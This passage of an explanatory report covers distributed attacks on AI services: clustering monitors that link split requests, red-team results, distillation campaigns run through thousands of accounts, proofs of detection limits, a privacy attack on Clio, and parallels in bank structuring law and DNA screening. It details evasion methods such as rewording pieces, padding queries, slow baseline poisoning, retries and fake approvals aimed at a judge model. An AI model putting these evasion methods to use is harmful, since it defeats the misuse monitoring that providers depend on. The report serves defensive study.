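An ordinary monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, caught only about a fifth of these distributed attacks. They could also complete more than twice as many actions before detection as attacks in a single conversation. On average, the monitor caught single-conversation attacks while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas a distributed attack could complete almost the whole break-in before being caught.

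### Grouping requests from different accounts

To catch distributed attacks, the researchers built a monitor that compares requests from all users as they arrive. It looks for suspicious requests that resemble each other, on the assumption that pieces of one task will share some content. This method doesn't require evidence that two accounts belong to the same person.

The monitor first gives each request, along with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It then converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It compares this embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of related requests. For an embedding *e* and cluster centres *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, it finds

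*j*\* = the *j* for which *e* · *c*ⱼ is largest,

where the dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. If the largest value is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre shifts slightly towards it.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and "Which row is the prize in?" becomes (0.8, 0.6). A cluster of questions about lockers is centred at (0.6, 0.8), and a cluster about the weather is centred at (0.96, −0.28). The question's dot product is 0.96 with the locker centre and 0.60 with the weather centre. With a threshold of 0.9, the question joins the locker cluster. Real embeddings have many more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

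In the last step, the monitor sends the evidence to a second language model if the current request is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster contains enough suspicious requests. To meet the second condition, the cluster's highest scores must reach a set total, and a minimum number of earlier requests must score above a certain level. Suppose the three highest scores must total at least 1.2, with each above 0.3. Requests from three accounts that score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40 would trigger a review, even though none would alone.

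The second model reads the current request and the most suspicious earlier ones, then allows or refuses the current request. Its instructions tell it to treat similar evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one. The monitor also removes exact duplicates, so copies of one request don't fill the space.

Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If 100,000 conversations form 500 clusters, each new request needs 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. Regrouping all the conversations could take about five billion. Few requests go to the second model, so the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor, while the other 1% took noticeably longer.

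### What the monitor caught

The researchers hid distributed attacks in a simulated stream of harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows how they performed with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
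| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary, less strict about false positives | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Stateful, less strict about false positives | 85% | 4.3% |

The ordinary monitor did better here than in the earlier test, where it caught a fifth of distributed attacks, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In this one, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

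The stateful monitor's clearest advantage is that it interrupts fewer ordinary users. To catch 85% of attacks at the higher ratio, it refused less than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor. But its error rate is still high for a large service. Even a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. The harmless conversations were also mostly general software and web tasks, and the rules forbade all the security exercises. The researchers acknowledge that such rules can block legitimate defensive work.

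The stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. The researchers counted the harmful steps that an attacker completed before the first refusal, using the full length of the attack if the monitor missed it. On a measure that focuses on the slowest detections, the count fell about 32%, from 37.2 steps with the ordinary monitor to 25.4 with the stateful one. Earlier detection would limit the damage, but an attacker could still do serious harm in 25 steps.

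Performance got worse as harmless traffic increased. With ten times as much, the stateful monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, up from about 3%, to catch roughly 85% of attacks. Its advantage in recall was about the same at both ratios in the table, but the researchers report that the advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic is very large.

A likely reason is that more harmless requests end up grouped with the attacker's. Suppose one in 1,000 harmless requests joins the attacker's cluster by mistake and looks moderately suspicious. With 10,000 harmless requests, about ten would join the attacker's three. With 100,000, about 100 would, and the second model reads only the highest-scoring requests. The operator can raise the thresholds to avoid constant reviews, but then a few weak signals no longer trigger a review. On a real service, misuse is probably much rarer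 than one conversation in a hundred.

A monitor that groups strangers' requests can also harm innocent users in a way that an ordinary monitor does not. If 30 students work on the same security exercise from separate accounts, their requests will look alike and arrive at about the same time. The monitor might refuse one student partly because of what the other 29 asked. The student couldn't know this, and the provider could hardly explain the decision without revealing something about the other conversations.

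### Two months of red-teaming

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and clusters, start new sessions and reset the monitor's memory, so they had far more information than a real attacker normally would.

The researchers found two main weaknesses. Different wording could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters and delay a review. Ambiguous requests could remain in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. To address these problems, the researchers checked several related clusters for each request, removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious evidence.

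Some attackers tried to fool the second model with fake approvals and fake safety ratings. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within a single conversation.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although the researchers had not designed it to. People attempting jailbreaks often reuse variations of the same attempt in new sessions and under new user IDs, so these variations end up in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

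Attackers who understand this could try to make their requests less alike. The researchers accept that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Sending the pieces to several companies also leaves each company with fewer requests to group. Companies could detect more of these attacks by sharing suspicious requests, but they would then have to show competitors some of their customers' conversations.

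## When accounts cannot be linked

A monitor that clusters requests from all users can catch a split task without knowing who sent each piece, but only if the pieces look suspicious or resemble each other. Otherwise the provider has to link the accounts that sent them, and anyone who runs thousands of accounts has a reason to hide the links. The best-documented examples come from *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

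Distillation is often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and Google offers it to its cloud customers. Anthropic and Google treat it as misuse when a rival collects the answers without permission. One answer about last month's sales figures does no damage, but training a rival model on millions of answers does, much as the car-park archive became revealing only once it held enough visits to compare.

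### Harvesting answers through thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

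These accounts were hard but not impossible to link. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic used metadata from the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. A provider can report only the campaigns whose accounts it has linked, so the published cases probably make linking look easier than it is.

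The campaigns grew, and in its September 2026 report Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from over 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The same report describes traffic that is much harder to recognise. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Each account averaged about six requests a day, written by real people who wanted the answers for their own reasons.

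Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed attempts to copy Google's Gemini models to private companies and researchers around the world, not just in China. In one campaign it identified more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised that campaign in real time.

The US government has concentrated on China. In April 2026, a White House memo described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies described millions of interactions with American models since at least late 2024.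 Their advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

### What the questions alone reveal

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, from October 2026, examines what a provider can still do when payment, network and device data no longer connect the accounts. The researcher used a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, treated each disguised internet address as an account, and added a simulated campaign of 50 accounts to each week's traffic. Together the 50 accounts sent about 1,640 questions a week, but each sent about as many as a typical user, so no single account stood out.

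The monitor converts each question into an embedding and summarises each account's questions as a topic fingerprint. It compares these fingerprints with traffic from the previous four weeks, then looks for groups of accounts whose fingerprints have shifted in the same direction. If 50 accounts suddenly ask about knitting patterns, their fingerprints all move towards that topic. The monitor raises an alarm if a group scores higher than nearly all the top-scoring groups of earlier weeks.

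An attacker can hide such a shift by adding ordinary questions to each account. If half of an account's questions are about other things, its fingerprint moves only half as far, but still towards knitting. The researcher therefore built a second detector that ignores how far each fingerprint has moved and compares only the directions. The table shows how often both detectors caught campaigns in 17 weeks of data that were not used to design them.

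| Simulated campaign | Detector affected by distance | Detector using direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a standard maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| Half dataset questions, half ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Real questions, chosen to be hard to detect | 0% | 4% |
| Random real questions | 0% | 0% |

Both detectors raised false alarms about 2% of the time. The second detector's result for padded campaigns ranged from 50% to 96%, depending on the campaign, the embedding model and how many accounts it monitored. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the dataset campaigns.

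The 50 colluding accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in the main tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When colluders were 2.5% of accounts or fewer, the researcher found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that detectors would catch a small campaign on a large service.

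### Why ordinary groups set the limit

Groups of ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will therefore find one every week, even if no one is copying the model.

Suppose the highest coordination score among groups of ordinary users is usually between 4 and 6, but a group of students reaches 7 in exam season. To avoid accusing the students, the provider has to set its threshold above 7. It will then miss a campaign that scores 6.5, even though no ordinary group scores that high in most weeks.

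If an ordinary group sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign would, no detector can do well. Let α be the share of campaign-free weeks in which the provider tolerates a false alarm, and π the share of weeks in which such a group appears. The chance of catching the campaign is then at most

α / π.

If α is 1% and a lookalike group appears in one week out of ten, the provider can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time, because any rule that caught it more often would also raise too many alarms about the lookalike group.

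Companies that test models before buying them are one such group. In the 17 weeks, the first detector in the table raised an alarm 87% to 88% of the time when a harmless group ran a standard maths test from three or ten accounts. It detects a coordinated change of subject, which may or may not be distillation, so a reviewer would have to look at the accounts before banning anyone.

Detection fails for a different reason when colluders make up a small share of the population, and better methods might reduce this failure. In larger simulated populations, the first detector stopped finding the colluding accounts, although the full group of colluders would still have scored above the threshold. A third detector, which scored many candidate groups, found them when the researcher set its threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds set in advance, its false-alarm rate was 5% at best, compared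 with a target of 1%.

An attacker can also make detection harder by growing a campaign slowly during the weeks that the monitor uses to learn what is normal. This reduced the direction-based detector's success rate from 98% to 32%, and those of two other detectors to 2% or less. A provider can keep an older, fixed reference for normal traffic alongside the recent one, but it becomes less reliable as ordinary traffic changes.

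In these experiments, evading detection made the training data less useful. A small model trained on 3,000 exchanges from the maths dataset gained 10.4 percentage points on a school maths test. Data from the best campaign that evaded every detector raised the model's score by 4.4 points, because the campaign's author had few questions that were both useful for training and typical of real users. This result comes from one small model and one test, and it doesn't apply to a relay like Moonshot's, whose customers continually supply natural questions.

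If each relaying account sends what an ordinary user would send, a monitor that reads only the questions cannot tell relays from ordinary users. In practice, a relay might be detectable because it mixes several customers' conversations in one account. The researcher did not simulate relays, so this work does not show how many could be detected this way.

### Two worlds with identical traffic

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) proves a related limit for split tasks. Suppose one account asks the treasure-hunt app for the row, and another asks for the column. The accounts might belong to two strangers who never meet, or to one cheat who combines the answers on paper. The app's records are the same in both cases, down to the wording and time of each question.

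A monitor that decides from those records must behave the same way in both worlds, or with the same probabilities if it makes random choices. If it allows both questions, the two honest players in the first world get one hint each, but the cheat in the second world learns which locker it is. If it refuses either question, it stops the cheat in the second world but also turns away an honest player in the first.

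More analysis of the same records won't distinguish the two worlds. Embeddings, suspicion scores, the model's internal activity and its draft answers all derive from the requests, so they are identical in both. A better model may identify exactly what each piece is useful for without revealing who will receive it. The provider needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a payment record.

### The price of a single attempt

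The provider can still stop attacks by refusing some harmless requests. The formula introduced earlier gives the attacker's lowest possible success rate when the attacker tries each step once:

success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of matching requests that the defender blocks during one attack campaign. A *matching* request comes from an ordinary user, and its answer would supply the same piece as one of the attacker's requests. *D* is the number of matching requests the defender would have to block to stop every task for certain. It equals the number of requests ordinary users make for the step in each task that the fewest of them request, added up over all the tasks.

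The formula follows because the defender can't tell the attacker's request from the matching ones. To block the attacker's request with probability *r*, it must block each matching request with the same probability. If it chooses the step in every task where blocking affects the fewest harmless requests, it blocks *rD* of them on average. Setting *rD* equal to *B* gives *r* = *B*/*D*, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − *B*/*D*.

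In the researchers' simplest case, 91 tasks have 365 steps between them, and one ordinary user requests each step. There are therefore 365 harmless matching requests, and *D* is 91, one for each task. A defender willing to refuse 1% of the harmless requests can block 3.65 of them on average, so

success = 1 − 3.65/91 ≈ 96%.

Stopping every task would mean refusing 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25%. These figures are for an ideal defender that remembers all traffic and knows exactly which piece each request would supply.

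The defender does much better if ordinary users return through familiar accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then refuse requests for sensitive pieces from new accounts and serve everyone else. This rule stopped every one-attempt attack and refused about 0.8% of matching requests in the researchers' larger set of harmless requests. When ordinary users also had new accounts, the refusal rate rose to the 17.5% reported earlier.

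### What retries do

Letting the attacker retry removes most of that advantage. With familiar accounts and a 1% limit on refusals of harmless requests, the attacker's minimum success rate was zero with one attempt per step, 37% with two, and 92% with sixteen.

For the general case, let *R* be the number of attempts allowed for each step, and let β be the share of harmless matching requests that the defender refuses. Ordinary users retry after a refusal too. If *d* is *D* divided by the number of ordinary users making matching requests, the limit becomes

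success = max{0, 1 − β / (*d* · [*R* − (*R* − 1)β])}.

With 365 users, *d* is 91/365, or about 0.25. If β is 1%, the attacker's success rate rises from 96% with one attempt to 98% with two and 99.2% with five. To stop a persistent attacker, the defender has to block every attempt, and ordinary users who need the same piece get blocked just as often, so the 1% allowance stops fewer attacks as the number of attempts grows.

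An attacker can also learn from each refusal. The researchers tested a learning program whose only feedback was whether the monitor allowed its own requests. Across 3,072 simulated settings, its median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach. The provider doesn't learn in the same way, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the person refused was an attacker.

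### Tests on 91 tasks

The researchers tested eight practical defences on 91 programming tasks, using 10 to 53 harmless matching requests for each piece. A defence could refuse at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows three of the eight, followed by three ideal monitors with information that a real provider would lack. The attacker made one attempt in every case.

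| Defence | Attack success | Matching harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a running summary of related requests | 98% | 0.6% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor with a second model as judge | 100% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, one record for all users | 0% | 22% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece, one record per account | 100% | 0% |
| True record of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

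Some of the same researchers had earlier designed TwinGate, a defence for traffic that a provider cannot trace to individual users. It estimates the intention behind a request, searches everyone's past requests for similar intentions and carries over the earlier decisions. In this test, it stayed within both limits only when it blocked nothing. Settings that met only the limit on matching requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

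The last three rows show why remembering past requests isn't enough. A monitor that keeps a single record for all users treats strangers as one person and refuses many of them, while one that keeps a record for each account misses an attacker who opens a new account for every request. Only the monitor that has information about where the answers go avoids both errors.

The clustering monitor did far better in its developers' own tests, probably because the harmless traffic there looked less like the attacks. Here the harmless users wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker. Performance on a real service would depend on how often its customers do the same, which public chat logs don't show. The researchers also adapted some of the defences to read only requests, although the originals could read answers or tool activity.

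A flaw in the test data nearly made the monitors look better than they were. Every harmless matching request began with the same 162 characters, which the attackers' requests lacked, and four of the eight monitors separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.99. When the researchers deleted the shared opening, the scores fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. Most of the monitors could still identify which requests supplied a relevant piece, so comprehension was not the main problem.

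The proof assumes that an attacker can obtain new accounts that the provider can't link to each other or distinguish from ordinary ones. It also treats the tasks as separate, so that blocking one request disrupts only one task. If tasks share steps, the provider can do better than the formula predicts. The experiments used synthetic tasks and didn't measure how often real attackers work this way. Accounts in the known distillation campaigns could be linked through payments, timing and repeated wording, so the proof is best read as a worst case for the provider.

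### Payment data and the cost of new accounts

Linking some of a campaign's accounts can help a monitor find the rest. In one test for *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others that moved in the same direction, which brought the total found to between 96% and 100%. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had chosen its thresholds with hindsight, but the result still suggests that payment records and query monitoring work better together than separately.

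Attackers already hide the payment details that would link their accounts. According to Anthropic, one of Alibaba's pools used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. Proxy services also pay with stolen cards. Payment data can also link accounts that aren't working together, since 40 employees may use the same company card without sharing answers.

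Raising the price of new accounts makes retries more expensive. Suppose an attacker needs four pieces, uses a new account for every attempt and gets past the monitor half the time. The task then takes eight accounts on average, which cost 80 cents in total at ten cents each, or $160 at $20 each. At $20 each, a campaign with 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, which might deter a small company but probably not a large one.

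Honest users pay the same fee, and $20 is a bigger burden for a student in a poor country than for an American firm. A refundable deposit would be fairer to people who can spare the money for a while. If someone uses a stolen card, the card's owner is charged the fee or deposit.

### Identity checks

Anthropic requires some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

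Checking identity only for suspicious accounts spares most people from handing over documents, but a careful relay may never arouse suspicion. Checking everyone would avoid relying on suspicion and make it much harder to open thousands of false accounts. It would also shut out people without accepted documents and discourage people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or a violent partner. The provider would then hold names alongside intimate conversations, and a single breach could expose both.

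*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* lists privacy-preserving credentials among possible remedies. These might make identity checks less intrusive. A trusted body could check a person's documents once and issue a digital proof that the person has not already opened an account. The AI provider could verify the proof without learning the person's name. This would make it harder for one attacker to pose as a hundred users, although the attacker could still recruit or pay a hundred people.

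Identity checks don't establish who reads the answers, because a real person can open an account and rent it to a reseller who pays enough. A commentary in Lawfare predicts that the grey market for American models in China will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because there is so much money to be made. It describes direct action against particular companies as more promising. A provider or government could take such action after identifying a campaign, but that wouldn't help them find one.

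### Limiting what the answers can do

A provider can also make the combined answers less useful without knowing who has them. If a company's AI agent can read calendars but has no permission to send email, splitting a request among five sessions won't get an email sent. Limited tool permissions work well when the harmful result has to happen on a system that someone controls, but they don't stop a user from copying text and assembling it elsewhere.

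Providers can make distillation less effective by changing the text their models produce. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes transcripts less valuable for training. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google has real-time defences that can make a copied model perform worse. When everyone gets summaries, honest users lose some detail, for instance when they want to check how the model reached an answer. If a provider gives worse answers only to accounts it suspects, a wrongly suspected customer may pay for those answers without learning why they are worse.

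### Contracts that forbid keeping records

Some business customers have *zero-retention* contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after responding. A hospital or law firm may need such a contract to protect its patients or clients. But a stateful monitor can't compare today's request with last week's if the provider has deleted last week's. Even the buffer of a user's most suspicious prompts would violate a strict zero-retention contract.

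Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways that state-linked biology researchers have evaded its controls. It argues that safe access to the most sensitive biological capabilities requires verifying users and retaining some data. This is a reasonable case for narrow exceptions to zero retention in dangerous fields, but a weaker one for storing every customer's conversations, especially since the two-worlds proof shows that even a complete record of requests may not reveal who is working together.

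Investigating a relay raises another privacy problem, because the conversations belong to people who never chose the service receiving them. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in exchanges that Chinese developers had passed to Claude. One Kimi user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, had submitted camera records about a person under surveillance. Anthropic could describe this case only because it read requests that the user thought were going to Moonshot.

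### Clio and CLIOPATRA

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to learn from conversations without having people read them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes its four stages. First, a small language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group. Finally, another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and summaries that score 3 or more pass.

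If 400 people ask for help with sourdough, an analyst might see only, in summary form, that users often ask why their bread hasn't risen. A similar summary could help detect misuse by showing that hundreds of accounts are making the same odd request. Investigators could then decide whether to look more closely.

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make such summaries reveal one person's secrets. They ran a local copy of Clio on a mix of real public chats and invented medical conversations. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could submit conversations to the system and read the published summaries. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. The model that checked the summaries for privacy missed major leaks.

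The attack worked on fewer people when the system analysed more conversations, although its answers stayed accurate with 100,000 conversations. The researchers did not attack the live service. When they reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk and said it was exploring protections, including better filters and tighter access to Clio.

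In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that had let outside researchers use Clio, and published summaries from the pilot. An external audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider someone who both submits conversations and reads the summaries, such as an acquaintance of one of the outside researchers. In their view, Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, possibly millions. The distillation campaigns suggest that a well-funded group could insert that many. A provider that can't link fraudulent accounts may therefore also struggle to protect its privacy tools from them.

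A formal guarantee would be stronger than several layers of filters. Annamalai and colleagues mention one comparable system, Urania, that offers one. Differential privacy, described earlier for payroll queries, is such a guarantee, and it holds even when an attacker has supplied much of the other data.

But protecting small groups also hides small attacks. If someone split a task into seven requests, those requests would either form a group too small for Clio to keep or disappear among ordinary conversations on the same subjects. Such summaries could help a provider notice thousands of accounts harvesting answers, but they are unlikely to reveal one person using seven accounts.

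## Rules written for the sum of the steps

American banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. They have an advantage over AI providers because they can add three cash deposits of $4,000 to get $12,000, but an AI provider has no similar way to total three questions about chemistry. US law requires banks to count related cash transactions together and makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid that requirement.

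### Three deposits

Banks, casinos and money transfer businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The report gives investigators a record of who handled the cash, without accusing anyone. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the congressional auditor GAO, the Treasury set the threshold in 1972. In 1987 it told banks to add up related transactions, because people were splitting large ones to stay under the threshold.

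The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches count toward the total. For example, if a bank knows that a café owner made three $4,000 cash deposits in one business day, it must treat them as a single $12,000 deposit.

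| Where and when she deposits $4,000 each time | Must a bank report the total? |
|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows all three are hers |
| One bank on Saturday, Sunday and Monday | Yes, because weekend deposits count as Monday's |
| One bank on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No, because no day's total exceeds $10,000 |
| Three banks on Monday | No, because no bank receives more than $4,000 |

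The separate offence of *structuring* covers the gaps in the last two rows. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who splits transactions at "one or more" institutions to evade the reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FinCEN (2025) explains that the offence covers any amount of cash, on one or more days. The café owner can legally bank each day's takings, but she commits a crime if she has all $12,000 on Monday and holds some back to avoid a report, even if she earned the money honestly and paid tax on it.

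If a bank suspects that someone has arranged transactions totalling at least $5,000 to evade the reports, it must also file a *suspicious activity report*. The counting rule works like a stateful monitor that tracks one day's transactions at one bank, while the offence can span several days and banks but depends on the person's reasons.

### Harm to honest depositors

Most of the reports go unread. Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download reports into their own systems, so the true share is somewhat higher. Nearly all the agencies that GAO surveyed used the reports and considered them important, but they don't need nearly this many. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and adjusting it each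 year would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The structuring offence has done more harm to individuals. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized assets, mainly for structuring. In 252 of the 278 cases they could classify, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or supported it. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

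If the aim was to find criminal money, these seizures were right about 9% of the time, or 17% if tax violations count. Many of the owners may still have committed the offence as Congress wrote it, because it also covers legally earned money. But the government is supposed to prove that the person knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, and the IRS usually looked for that proof only after taking the money. A judge can issue a seizure warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard, and agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions to meet it.

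A pattern can have an innocent explanation. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises might deposit $9,000 whenever the safe fills up. In 54 of the cases, owners gave the IRS explanations or defences that TIGTA's auditors judged realistic, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered them. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The Institute for Justice (2019), which represented some of the owners, describes two who never faced criminal charges but recovered their money only after years of legal proceedings.

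The IRS changed its policy in October 2014 and generally stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the fiscal year that ended just before the change to 22 in the next. Congress made the change permanent in 2019. According to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, the IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. The owner is also entitled to a prompt hearing. Structuring is still a crime, so a prosecutor could still charge the café owner.

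Banks had their own reason to report too much, because a missed report could cost them more than a needless one. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told them that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. PYMNTS reported that Treasury officials acknowledged the perceived duty to report every borderline case had "flooded the system with noise". According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a senior Treasury official said it was inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for structuring.

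The Treasury is considering higher thresholds that would also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This resembles the rule that worked best in the tests on unlinkable accounts, where the defender served familiar accounts and refused sensitive requests from new ones. In some places, though, the threshold has gone down. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

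### DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks. *Synthesis screening* means checking these orders for dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Like an outcome rule, it depends on what the DNA could help someone make, but it applies only to DNA ordered this way.

In the United States, screening was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026, the government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that produce it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders of 50 base pairs (letters) or more, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in about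 October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, other countries or machines already in use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend screening to everyone else by passing legislation that has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and neglects other routes to a dangerous organism, which is the usual weakness of a modality rule.

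The length threshold is a compromise between missed orders and false alarms. There are 4ⁿ possible sequences of *n* letters. For ten letters that is about a million, so any given ten-letter sequence would appear roughly 3,000 times in a random text as long as the human genome. For 50 letters the number has 31 digits, so a chance match is practically impossible. DNA from harmless organisms can still trigger an alarm, because they share stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives.

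Lowering the threshold makes splitting a task more work. Earlier federal guidance set the threshold at 200 letters. If a print shop refuses any job containing 200 consecutive letters of a banned song, someone who wants a 2,000-letter song could have it printed in 11 pieces. If the shop lowers the limit to 50 letters, they need at least 41. But pieces shorter than the threshold still pass, however low it is, and if several shops print them, no shop has the whole song.

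Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the new policy but objects that someone could spread short orders among many suppliers, according to 王. In an FBI-approved test published in 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues placed split and otherwise disguised orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped. The test took place before the new policy, and because it combined several kinds of disguise, it doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone. It still suggests that voluntary screening was easy to get past.

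Even perfect screening by every supplier would not fully solve this, because each would see only its own orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. The group wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through. Meeting these goals would make it much harder to buy a dangerous sequence whole.

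Suppliers would have to share records to detect split orders. A central service could keep a coded fingerprint of each short order and flag orders placed with different suppliers that fit together into something dangerous. SecureDNA, a screening service that Esvelt helped to found, already compares encrypted orders with a list of hazards, so suppliers do not have to reveal their customers' designs. To match orders over time, the service would have to keep some trace of every order, including harmless ones, because nobody knows in advance which pieces will matter.

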